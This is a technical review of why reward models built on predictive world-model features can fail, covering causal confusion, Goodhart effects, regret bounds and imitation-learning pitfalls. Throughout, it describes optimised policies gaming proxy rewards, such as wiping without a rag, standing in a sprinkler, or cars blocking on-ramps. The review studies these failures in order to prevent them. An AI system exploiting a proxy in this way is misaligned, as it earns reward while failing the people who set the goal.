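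The most realistic evidence comes from DROID, a collection of videos of remotely operated robot arms in many rooms, where the scene, lighting and objects change between recordings. Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained action-conditioned JEPAs on these videos, and in the runs that went on long enough, only about 1% of the variation in the codes occurred within a recording. Substituting actions from a different recording barely changed the predictions. Plans made with the collapsed models were no closer to the human operator's path than leaving the arm still. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated cube-moving task, where codes clustered by background and planning became significantly worse.

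Some information is missing because a single sharp image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that an encoder that sees one frame at a time must give the same code to two states with identical positions and opposite velocities, however large the network is. They found that linear probes of published LeWorldModel encoders on four tasks explained about 94% to 98% of the variation in position, but did no better than chance on velocity. A reward based on the distance between the current code and the code of a goal image therefore cannot distinguish a robot that stops at the goal from one that passes through it at speed.

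Adding an explicit motion code, computed from the differences between successive position codes, brought a simulated pendulum 55% closer to its goal in a task that required it to stop there. The same change did not improve planning on real images from a block-pushing benchmark. The problem doesn't affect every predictive reward model. In REED's tests on state variables, the input included the walking robot's speeds, and Dreamer's latent state includes information from earlier frames.

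### What this means for a reward head

None of these studies trained a reward model from human judgements, so they are mainly relevant to the first claim in the worry, that prediction favours some features regardless of how much they matter to the outcome. The form of the labels partly determines whether a reward head then relies on correlates.

Suppose a frozen encoder has kept information about the room but lost information about the robot's movements. A success classifier trained on single recordings can learn which rooms had more successes, and it will look accurate on new recordings from the same rooms. If a Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of clips from the same room, the room adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels out. The model then gives every pair a probability of 0.5, and the designers would notice that something was wrong. If the clips in a pair come from different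 rooms, the room can help predict the labels and the fault may go unnoticed.

A reward for being in a particular room gives a policy little to exploit and nothing to learn from, because the policy can rarely change rooms. A correlate that the policy controls is more dangerous. In the earlier example, where the features recorded the arm but not the cup, a policy could get the reward by moving the arm to the rewarded position without the cup.

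In REED and other designs where the labels also train the encoder, the encoder can recover a missing cause if it is needed to predict the labels. But the reward model can use a correlate that is already encoded sooner, and if that correlate explains nearly all the labels, little error remains to train the encoder to represent the cause.

### Actions as a remedy

One possible remedy is to tell the model about actions. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which training objectives guarantee a code that is good enough for choosing actions. They call a code sufficient if two states can share it only when every action has the same long-term value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Let $Z_t$ be the code and $A_t$ the action. They compared three objectives:

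| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for every state-based reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ | No |
| Inverse | $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | No |

They illustrated the two failures with a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The inverse objective rewards information about which action the agent took. The fruit falls whatever the agent does, so the code recorded its position poorly and the agent played badly. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. The action alone sets the gripper's next state, so its present state does not help a model that predicts the future without the action as input. The code from the state-only objective identified the gripper's state no better than chance. The forward objective worked in both versions.

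The theorem assumes perfect training, data that cover every state and a code with unlimited capacity, so it doesn't contradict the failures on fixed backgrounds and DROID, where the predictors also received actions. An unlimited code can hold both the background and the robot, but in a limited code they compete for space, and conditioning on the action only favours the robot. Levy and colleagues likewise derive that action conditioning should favour features the agent affects, though they tested this only with an image in place of the action.

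Pendharkar's random patch falls outside the theorem for another reason. The reward depended on whether the action matched the patch, not on the state alone. The action-conditioned version reached only 52% accuracy on the patch. If the next image had shown whether the action matched, the patch would have helped predict that image, and a forward objective would have favoured keeping it. Prediction is therefore more likely to preserve a cause of reward when the cause has visible consequences. Metcalf and colleagues had this situation in mind when they argued that people judge outcomes.

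Inverse dynamics is a stronger constraint because a small network must work out the action from two successive codes, which is impossible if the codes describe only the background. On DROID, this loss raised the plans' score to 31%, where 0% is an arm that stays still and 100% is the human operator's path. Karmann and colleagues gave four simulated tasks a wood-grain background that differed between episodes. Average planning success over short horizons was 20% for LeWorldModel and 77% with inverse dynamics.

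A representation learned with inverse dynamics may keep little besides what the agent controls. In Pong, an inverse-dynamics model kept the bats but lost the ball and the score. In a three-dot version of Sobal and colleagues' experiment, a plain JEPA located the stationary dot but not the one the actions moved. With inverse dynamics, the result was the opposite. For the robot that feeds a patient, such a representation might include the spoon but not the patient's mouth.

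Better demonstrations might not help. Pendharkar's inverse-dynamics encoder kept the patch when the recorded actions usually matched it, but nothing else in those images revealed the action. A spoon's movement reveals the action by itself, so the network can predict the action without locating the mouth. Distractors can also weaken the method. In *CF-JEPA*, an inverse-dynamics model's performance on a two-room navigation task fell from 0.98 with two distractors to 0.46 with 32 (*CF-JEPA*, 2026). The performance of a model that separates controllable features from the rest fell only from 0.95 to 0.82.

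MotionJEPA avoids the dependence on actions by training the codes of two successive frames to predict an embedding of the difference between the images. It kept the ball, bats and score in Pong with errors of 0.005 or less, and reached 82% planning success on the wood-grain tasks, or 86% when combined with inverse dynamics. However, its extra loss encourages the model to encode anything that moves, whether or not the reward depends on it.

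### Rewards as a remedy

A more direct remedy is to train the encoder to predict the reward as well as the next code. In Pendharkar's experiments, this preserved features that determined the reward, while probes recovered irrelevant features only at chance. The method needed few reward labels. With labels on 2% of steps, a probe recovered the random patch with 77% accuracy, and with labels on 5%, it recovered the patch perfectly.

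These were true rewards, and Pendharkar planted no correlate alongside the patch. When the labels correlate with both lemon scent and scrubbing, a reward loss can preserve either. A reward loss may also preserve features nobody labelled. When Levy and colleagues trained an encoder to reconstruct one image in a linked pair, the other image became almost as easy to decode, although this test used only one random seed. A reward loss might similarly lead an encoder to keep features that are predictively linked to the loss's target, including correlates. Rakelly and colleagues prove that adding current-reward prediction to the inverse objective does not guarantee a sufficient representation, because two states with equal rewards now can lead to different rewards later.

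Bisimulation takes later rewards into account. For a given policy, it defines the distance between two states as

$$d(s, s') = |r(s) - r(s')| + \gamma\, W_d(P_s, P_{s'})$$

where $P_s$ is the distribution of states that follow $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $W_d$ measures how far apart two such distributions are, using $d$ itself. States with the same reward now and equivalent futures are at distance zero. An encoder trained to match these distances drops a background that has no effect on reward and keeps a random cue that determines it. This is almost exactly what a reward model needs, provided that $r$ is the true reward.

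When $r$ is the reward model's own output, the method is circular. If the hotel manager's learned score depends only on scent, a spotless unscented room and a filthy unscented room receive the same reward. If their scents also change in the same way, the distance between them is zero, and training pushes the encoder to give them the same code. The encoder is therefore pushed to keep scent and discard cleanliness, even though the reward should depend on cleanliness rather than scent. The dynamics loss that Verma and Metcalf tried as a control grouped states in much this way. New comparisons could still correct the score, but only if training on them also updates the encoder to distinguish the two rooms.

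## When does a good predictor of the outcome make a bad reward?

A reward head learns from labelled behaviour to estimate how likely success is, given the features available to it. Once a policy is trained on that reward, the policy's behaviour determines which features appear. A feature that used to predict success may then stop predicting it, because it now appears for a different reason.

### A robot that wipes without a rag

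Suppose a person records training episodes by steering a robot that must wipe a stain off a table. The stain comes off only if the robot makes a wiping motion while holding a rag. The robot makes the motion in 60% of the episodes, and it holds the rag in 90% of those. So it succeeds in 54% of all episodes, wipes with an empty gripper in 6%, and doesn't wipe in the other 40%.

Suppose the reward model's features record the motion but not the rag or the stain. A model that predicts success whenever it detects motion is right in 54% + 40% = 94% of the episodes. If it is trained to estimate the probability of success, it assigns a reward of 0.9 to motion and 0 otherwise, which matches the success rates in the training data.

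Fetching the rag takes time, for which the designers subtract 0.2 from the reward.

| Behaviour | Learned reward | Cost | Net learned reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the rag and wipe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Wipe without the rag | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that maximises the learned reward wipes with an empty gripper every time and never removes a stain.

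More careful demonstrations would not help. If the robot had held the rag in 99.9% of the wiping episodes, the reward would be 99.94% accurate and would give 0.999 for motion. Wiping without the rag would still score 0.2 higher. The same problem can arise when the reward depends partly on the rag. If it gave 1 for wiping with the rag and 0.85 for wiping without it, the extra 0.15 would not make up for the 0.2 lost by fetching it.

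If the features did record the stain, a reward based on it would be 100% accurate, and with enough labels training would favour that reward. However, only the 6% of episodes with empty-handed wiping show that the motion can occur without success, and a random sample of 20 labelled episodes has a 29% chance of containing none of them.

### Observing a feature and setting it

The 0.9 in this example is $P(\text{clean} \mid \text{motion})$, the share of clean tables among the episodes in which the robot wiped. To find out what wiping achieves, the designers need $P(\text{clean} \mid do(\text{motion}))$, the share of tables that would be clean if an outside intervention made the robot wipe in every episode and changed nothing else.

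A causal model makes it possible to calculate the second quantity. It gives each variable a probability that depends on its direct causes. If the person checks for a rag before deciding whether to wipe, the model is

$$P(\text{rag}, \text{motion}, \text{clean}) = P(\text{rag})\, P(\text{motion} \mid \text{rag})\, P(\text{clean} \mid \text{rag}, \text{motion})$$

An intervention on motion removes the middle factor, because the person's habits no longer determine whether the robot wipes. This rule is called truncated factorisation, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use it to define what makes a model causal. Suppose the robot also held the rag in a quarter of the episodes without wiping, which are 10% of the total. It then held the rag in 64% of all episodes, and

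$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{motion}) = \frac{0.54}{0.60} = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{clean} \mid do(\text{motion})) = P(\text{rag}) = 0.64$$

The two differ because motion was evidence that the robot had a rag, and forcing the motion removes that evidence. The trained policy also controls whether the robot has a rag. If it makes the robot move without one, the probability of a clean table is 0.

At the start of training, a policy that imitates the demonstrations produces motion for much the same reasons as the person did, so the observed probability is about right. Each update then makes motion more common because motion is rewarded, whether or not there is a rag. The observed probability therefore becomes a worse guide as optimisation proceeds, and the interventional probability becomes more relevant. A conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, argues similarly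 that a correlation between a metric and its target does not show whether the target will keep improving as the metric does.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a reward predictor that fits past data but misleads a planner. An agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. In the past, the agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A model trained on this experience to predict reward from the actions alone, without seeing which bear appeared, therefore predicts almost 1 for a visit followed by a hug. An agent that commits to a hug in advance actually averages 0.25. A planner using this model goes to the forest, even though staying at home earns 0.6 and even an agent that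 looks before hugging averages only 0.5 in the forest.

The bear is a confounder because it affects both the action and the outcome and is missing from the model's input. Rezende and colleagues point out that any information the policy used and the model lacks has the same effect. This compounds the problem of lost features from the previous section. When an encoder drops the rag, the reward head loses a useful input and also begins to attribute the rag's contribution to motion.

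Researchers have proposed giving the model a quantity that lies between the policy's internal state and its action. Given this quantity, the action carries no further information about the bear. Engineers can do this for a policy they built, but not for a person with a joystick. Another solution is to collect data with actions chosen independently of the state, though the researchers note that such behaviour rarely reaches interesting states in complex environments.

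A policy can make the same mistake about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models that choose the next action by predicting it from what came before. If the people in the training data had information that the model lacks, the model treats its own actions as evidence of that information. For example, a robot could start wiping and then predict the rest of the episode as though it had a rag. The paper calls this a delusion and shows that it disappears if the model treats its actions as interventions, or if the people had no hidden information.

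### Three kinds of misleading predictor

Wiping motion is a partial cause of success because it helps remove the stain, but only with a rag. The spoon's position in the feeding task is similar, since the true reward depends on it but the learned reward used it in the wrong form. Tien and colleagues distinguish this incomplete use of causal variables from reliance on irrelevant variables that happen to correlate with them. Deleting an irrelevant feature helps, but deleting motion would make the reward worse at judging wiping.

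A game's score display changes as a result of success. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined which parts of the screen most affected the learned reward in two Atari games. In Breakout it was usually the ball, but in Seaquest it was the score display. The Seaquest reward could work by detecting any change in the score's pixels, without reading the digits. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already covered the score with a black background for this reason.

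An ordinary Seaquest policy cannot change the score display without scoring, so a reward based on the display is accurate as long as the display is there. Rewarding a predictor becomes dangerous when the policy can produce it without achieving the outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a small simulated example in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A policy optimised on this proxy received a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the policy it was meant to improve on.

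In a successful recording, later frames usually show a cleaner table, but elapsed time doesn't cause the cleaning. *UR-VC* (2026) notes that when a training method judges actions by the increase in a time-based label, that increase contains no information about which action was better. In a 10-second episode, the label rises by 0.1 every second, whether the robot is wiping or has just dropped the rag.

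Some features predict the outcome because they share a cause with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that are both longer and better. A reward model may learn to use length to predict quality, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers of the same quality.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call such failures causal Goodhart when an intervention breaks the relationship between a measure and a goal. The intervention may change a cause the two share, change something on the path from the goal to the measure, or set the measure directly, as the robot in the sprinkler does. In two other variants, selecting high scores is enough to cause the failure, because high scores contain more lucky error (regressional Goodhart) or come from unusual conditions (extremal Goodhart). The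 wiping robot is closest to what they call a cobra effect, in which an agent responding to an incentive changes a cause the designer overlooked. These variants can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that causal and regressional Goodhart will look similar in its experiments, so a fall in true reward would not show whether causal confusion was responsible.

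### What an action causes and what the reward depends on

Metcalf and colleagues hoped that learning the effects of actions would help a reward model judge outcomes. This involves two causal questions: what happens to the table if the robot wipes without a rag, and whether the reward should depend on the stain, the motion or something else.

A dynamics model can answer the question about the table under certain conditions. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove that

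$$P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}, \text{action}) = P(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}, do(\text{action}))$$

where the history is everything recorded up to that point, provided that two main requirements hold. No unrecorded information may influence both the action and the next state, and the data must include the action in question after that history. They also assume that setting an action changes only how the action is chosen, and that an action has the same effect whether someone chose it or set it. The model doesn't have to observe everything. An unknown weight or friction makes predictions uncertain, but it biases them only if the person choosing the actions knew about it and the record doesn't show it. Randomised exploration satisfies both requirements, because chance chooses the actions and every action has some probability.

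*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the requirements as realistic in fully recorded simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups, but less so in open-ended settings, where it recommends resetting the scene and trying the alternative actions.

Expert demonstrations often don't include the relevant actions. If an expert always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state without using the action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in world models trained on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The expert nearly always moves towards the block when far from it. The researchers kept the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less in states where the goal strongly constrained the expert's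 behaviour, and they found the same pattern in three other tasks.

Models were also tested on new goals that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. When the new goal involved contact with objects, prediction errors were much larger, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even for models that received the true state instead of images. When the goal involved only free movement, these models planned about as well as before, or better. So for a task like wiping, a model trained only on competent demonstrations might predict a clean table after the robot wipes without a rag. Even a reward that measured the stain correctly would then be high for wiping without a rag, because it would be computed from the predicted outcome.

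Even if exploration fixes this and the model correctly predicts that the stain will remain, that doesn't settle what the reward depends on. A dynamics model learns from states, actions and next states, which would be the same whether the designers wanted a clean table, a wiping motion or a high score. No amount of such data can distinguish between these goals. In the wiping example, the dynamics model could predict a dirty table while the reward head, whose only input is the motion, assigned a reward of 0.9. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) also treats the dynamics model and the reward as separate, because a policy that compares actions by their predicted consequences needs a utility function as well.

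Only the reward labels can show what the reward depends on, and they have to meet similar requirements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the pair of answers shown to a person as a treatment, in the sense of a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Associations between answers and choices have a causal meaning if three assumptions hold:

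1. The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
2. Nothing unrecorded affects both which pair people see and what they prefer.
3. Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Ordinary data collection easily violates the second assumption. If medical experts ask more specialised questions and also prefer technical answers, a reward model may learn that everyone wants jargon in answers to such questions. The third assumption cannot hold for whole texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume instead only that every combination of the features that matter to people has some chance of appearing. If professional topics always come with a formal tone, no analysis of the preferences can separate the effects of topic and tone. Designers would have to collect new comparisons that vary one without the other, or use data sources in which the correlation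 differs.

Exploration that is good enough for the dynamics model may not be enough for the reward model, which learns only from labeled episodes. If a robot wipes without a rag thousands of times while exploring, the dynamics model learns what happens, but the reward model learns nothing from those episodes unless someone labels some of them.

### Does a causal world model give a causal reward?

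Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A capable agent with a good world model would then understand causes, so one might expect its reward to be causal too, which would close this gap.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which a utility function evaluates. An intervention then changes the environment, for example by shifting a variable or fixing its value. The agent knows which intervention occurred but cannot retrain. Anyone who knows the agent's best decision for every such intervention, and for every random mixture of them, can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. The proof calculates these probabilities from the mixtures at which the best decision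 changes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall in utility when that shortfall is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities.

This theorem doesn't show that a reward model built on good dynamics will be causal. It assumes that the utility function is known, whereas a reward model is needed because the true reward is unknown. It also shows that robust behaviour requires a causal model, but not that predictive training produces either. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. They have proved the result only for decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifications, though they expect it to extend to decisions that do, such as a robot's actions.

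Another theorem in the same paper adds slightly to the worry. Given a causal model, one can find the best policy for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables, including a mistaken one. A robot with an accurate model of wiping, rags and stains would more reliably discover that the learned reward doesn't require a rag.

The theorem applies more directly to the reward model itself, because predicting a label is a decision that doesn't affect the environment and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. A reward model that stayed accurate under all the interventions in the theorem, including ones on the motion, the rag and the stain, would therefore have to encode how these are causally related to the label. But designers need to find out whether their model is this robust, and accuracy on ordinary held-out episodes doesn't establish that.

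### When low error guarantees low regret

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. Low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, a result that *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits to Fluri and colleagues (2025). A short calculation shows why, and when a guarantee is possible.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward on the training data. Let $p$ be the smallest share of the data taken up by any situation that a policy could bring about. A policy can make a situation at most $1/p$ times as common as it was in the data, so the average error under any policy is at most $\varepsilon/p$. The learned reward may overrate the policy it favours by this much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, which gives

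$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{p}$$

In the wiping example, the situations are the four combinations of motion and rag, and the rarest is empty-handed wiping, with $p = 0.06$. The learned reward is wrong by 0.1 in 54% of episodes and by 0.9 in 6%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.108 and the bound is 3.6, which is useless because no policy here can lose more than 1. If the rag is present in 99.9% of the wiping episodes, $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 90, to 0.0012. But $p$ also falls, to 0.0006, so the bound is about 4.0, and the policy still fails just as completely.

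For fixed data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. With $p = 0.06$, an error below 0.003 keeps regret under 0.1. A reward that ignores the rag and the stain has an error of at least 0.06, which is too high to meet this bound. But a robot with a camera has so many possible situations that $p$ is practically zero, and no realistic error is low enough.

More refined results replace $p$ with coverage, a measure of how well the data represent the behaviour of the policies that matter. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that worst-case regret must depend on both the error and the coverage. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which a model is wrong about only one sequence of $L$ actions, predicting a 3/4 chance of reward when the true chance is 1/4. The planner chooses this sequence, which can be up to $2^L$ times rarer in the training data than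 under the planner, or about a million times rarer for 20 actions.

Collecting labels where the policy is likely to go can restore a guarantee. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret using the reward's error on the labelled examples and a coverage factor. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper's method chooses examples that keep it small. These examples have to cover the policy that scores best under the current reward, the one that scores best under the true reward, and a range of policies in between. Because the true reward is unknown, the method covers a class of possible rewards, and the guarantee depends on which rewards that class includes. If none of them depended on the rag, the method might never select empty-handed wiping for labelling.

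Another way is to keep the policy close to the behaviour on which the reward was accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ under a base policy, such as the one that produced the data. Let $G$ be a new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in average learned reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

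$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the states and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. It becomes very large if the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does.

The motion reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true success. For a policy that always wipes with the rag, $\chi^2$ is $1/0.54 - 1 \approx 0.85$, and the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 76%. For a policy that always wipes without the rag, $\chi^2$ is $1/0.06 - 1 \approx 15.7$, and the guaranteed minimum is below zero. One way to apply the theorem is to subtract $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the learned reward during training, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.21. The penalty is 0.81 for always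 wiping without the rag and 0.19 for always wiping with it. This difference is much larger than the 0.2 that the robot saves by not fetching the rag. The policy that does best after the penalty wipes every time and holds the rag in about 85% of attempts. This raises true success from 54% to 85%, although the learned reward is still the same with or without the rag.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in five settings, mostly with hand-written rewards and without predictive features, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models built on such features. In a traffic simulator, the true reward fell as total commuting time rose, but the policy was trained to maximise average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Without the penalty, the optimised self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed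 freely while other cars waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for human-like driving, −57.38 after unrestricted optimisation and −1.15 with the penalty.

Chatbot training usually penalises differences in the choice of action instead. The two penalties are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer, but small differences in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the best penalty on actions left patients slightly worse off than the base policy, while the best penalty on states and actions brought them close to the result of training on the true reward. However, the researchers reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way, and could only estimate $r$ from labelled behaviour.

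## What has imitation learning shown about causal confusion?

The term causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed, much as a success classifier learns to predict a label. Once the policy runs, its own actions determine what it observes next, so a feature that predicted the expert's actions can mislead it, as wiping motion did in the rag example.

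### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem by comparing two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for many moments in a row, so the light predicts braking very well, and the network that receives the full images learns to brake only when the light is on. But the light comes on only after the car brakes, so this network doesn't stop for a pedestrian in the road. Both networks fit the recordings, but the one with the masked dashboard drives better even though it has less information.

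The researchers tested this on five tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In each task, they compared two imitators with the same network design and demonstrations, but gave one the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a number in the corner of the screen. The imitator with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings more accurately but earned less reward when it played.

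De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that didn't (0.83 compared with 0.99), but it averaged more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4).

Their remedy has two stages. If an observation consists of $n$ separate features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes of the expert's action. Let $G$ be a list of $n$ ones and zeros that marks the features in one of these sets. A single network $f$ learns a policy for every set:

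$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\ G])$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a 0 in $G$ removes the corresponding feature from the input. Training picks $G$ at random. The hill-climbing task has three features (position, speed and previous action), so there are eight policies, one for each $G$. The policy for $G = (1, 1, 0)$ ignores the previous action.

The second stage uses interventions to find the right $G$. One version runs the policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. The other runs one policy per episode, records the total true reward, and estimates which features raise it. After tens of episodes on the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this reward-based version performed nearly as well as the imitator trained without the extra input, and it identified the true causes. GAIL, a competing method that trains the imitator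 to behave like the expert, needed about 1,500 episodes on the hopping task. The expert-query version closed only part of the gap on these two tasks and did not work on the games.

Statistical tests on the recordings could not replace the interventions. A standard test checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In the hill-climbing task, the previous state and action fully determine position and speed, so the test found almost no information in them (0.013 and 0.019 bits), although both were causes of the action. It found slightly more in the irrelevant feature (0.027 bits).

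The method also needs features that represent causes and correlates separately. When the researchers mixed the three hill-climbing inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the reward-based version and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. This could be an obstacle for reward models built on predictive features, because next-state prediction doesn't require each entry of a code to represent only one thing.

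### Why time makes the problem hard

Behaviour is usually smooth, so the previous action is nearly always a good guess at the next one. An imitation policy can therefore learn to just repeat the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. Suppose a 100-step recording shows a car waiting at a red light and then driving off. A policy that always repeats the last action is 99% accurate on this recording, because it is wrong only when the car starts, but it would never drive off if it controlled the car.

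Wen and colleagues expect this problem when successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Two successive camera frames may be enough to work it out. Features trained with inverse dynamics are designed to make that action recoverable.

The team tested the idea on six simulated robots. The imitator saw the last two observations, with the robots' speeds hidden. The team then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was lower for the imitator's actions than for the expert's on all six robots, and about eight times lower on the hopping robot. Some imitators never moved from their starting position.

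Their remedy trains an adversary to recover the previous action from the imitator's features and the correct next action, and trains the encoder to prevent this. The encoder therefore loses only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. On the hopping robot, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, but the imitator's error in predicting the expert's actions rose about tenfold, so choosing a policy by held-out accuracy would have selected the one with the lower reward.

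Speed can mislead an imitator in the same way. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), simulated cars often failed to start again after stopping, because a stationary car in the demonstrations usually stays stationary. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and it caused a larger share of failures as they increased the demonstrations from 2 hours to 100.

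They reduced the problem by training the camera encoder to predict the car's speed as well as the driver's actions, so that it would learn visual cues about how fast to drive. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

An extra prediction task can also make matters worse. In *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained its encoder to predict that number. Accuracy improved on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the histories that arise when a robot makes mistakes and corrects them. The result is also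 a reason to be cautious about probes, because a probe can find the right quantity in an encoder's representation on expert data even if the encoder computes it from cues that fail elsewhere.

### Noise that links states to actions

In the copycat and inertia problems, the misleading feature is in the imitator's input. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, study a cause that is missing from the recordings. A pilot tries to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. A gust pushes the drone to the left and is still turning it left a moment later, while the pilot steers right. The recording then links being on the left with turning left. If $s_t$ is the state, $\pi_E(s_t)$ the pilot's intended action and $u_t$ a gust that affects two successive actions, the recorded actions are

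$$a_{t-1} = \pi_E(s_{t-1}) + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}, \qquad a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ affects $a_t$ directly. It also affects $s_t$, because the state depends on the previous action.

Suppose $s_t$ is the drone's distance from the line, each action adds to it, and the pilot always tries to correct half of it, so $\pi_E(s) = -0.5s$. If the gusts are independent and equally strong, the variance of the distance is four times that of a gust. The shared gust then adds 0.25 to the slope that behavioural cloning learns, making it −0.25 instead of −0.5. The imitator corrects half as strongly as the pilot, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

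Swamy and colleagues solve this with an instrument, a source of variation that affects the state but is independent of the shared gust. The previous state $s_{t-1}$ qualifies because it came before the gust $u_{t-1}$. In the example, each extra metre of distance at the previous step is associated with an extra 0.75 metres now and a change of −0.375 in the action. Dividing −0.375 by 0.75 gives −0.5, the pilot's true rule. On three simulated control tasks, algorithms based on this idea came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. If a gust lasts longer, the instrument has to be an earlier state, which predicts the present state less well.

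*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such noise as confounding that the expert doesn't take into account. The bear in the forest is different because the agent saw it and used it to choose an action.

### Robots that count time instead of events

Elapsed time can also stand in for progress. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested policies that have to remember what they have done, using two simulated tasks. In one, a robot picks up and places a cube a given number of times and then presses a button. In the other, it swings the cube between two targets. The main policy's memory holds 32 camera frames, spaced evenly over the episode and stamped with the time.

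In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on the pick-up task and 80% on the swinging task, about twice as often as always guessing the most common number would. For regular demonstrations from two collections of real robot recordings, it was correct over 92% of the time.

To test whether the policy used this correlation, Zhang and An paused the robot twice for five seconds. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on the pick-up task and from 44 to 10 on the swinging task, mostly because the robot pressed the button too early. On the pick-up task, all 16 attempts that required one repetition succeeded, and all 34 that required more failed. The researchers then repeated the pauses but kept those frames out of the memory and stopped the time stamps from advancing. The number of successes returned to within three of the original,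 so the pauses had reduced success through their effect on the memory, not by physically disturbing the robot.

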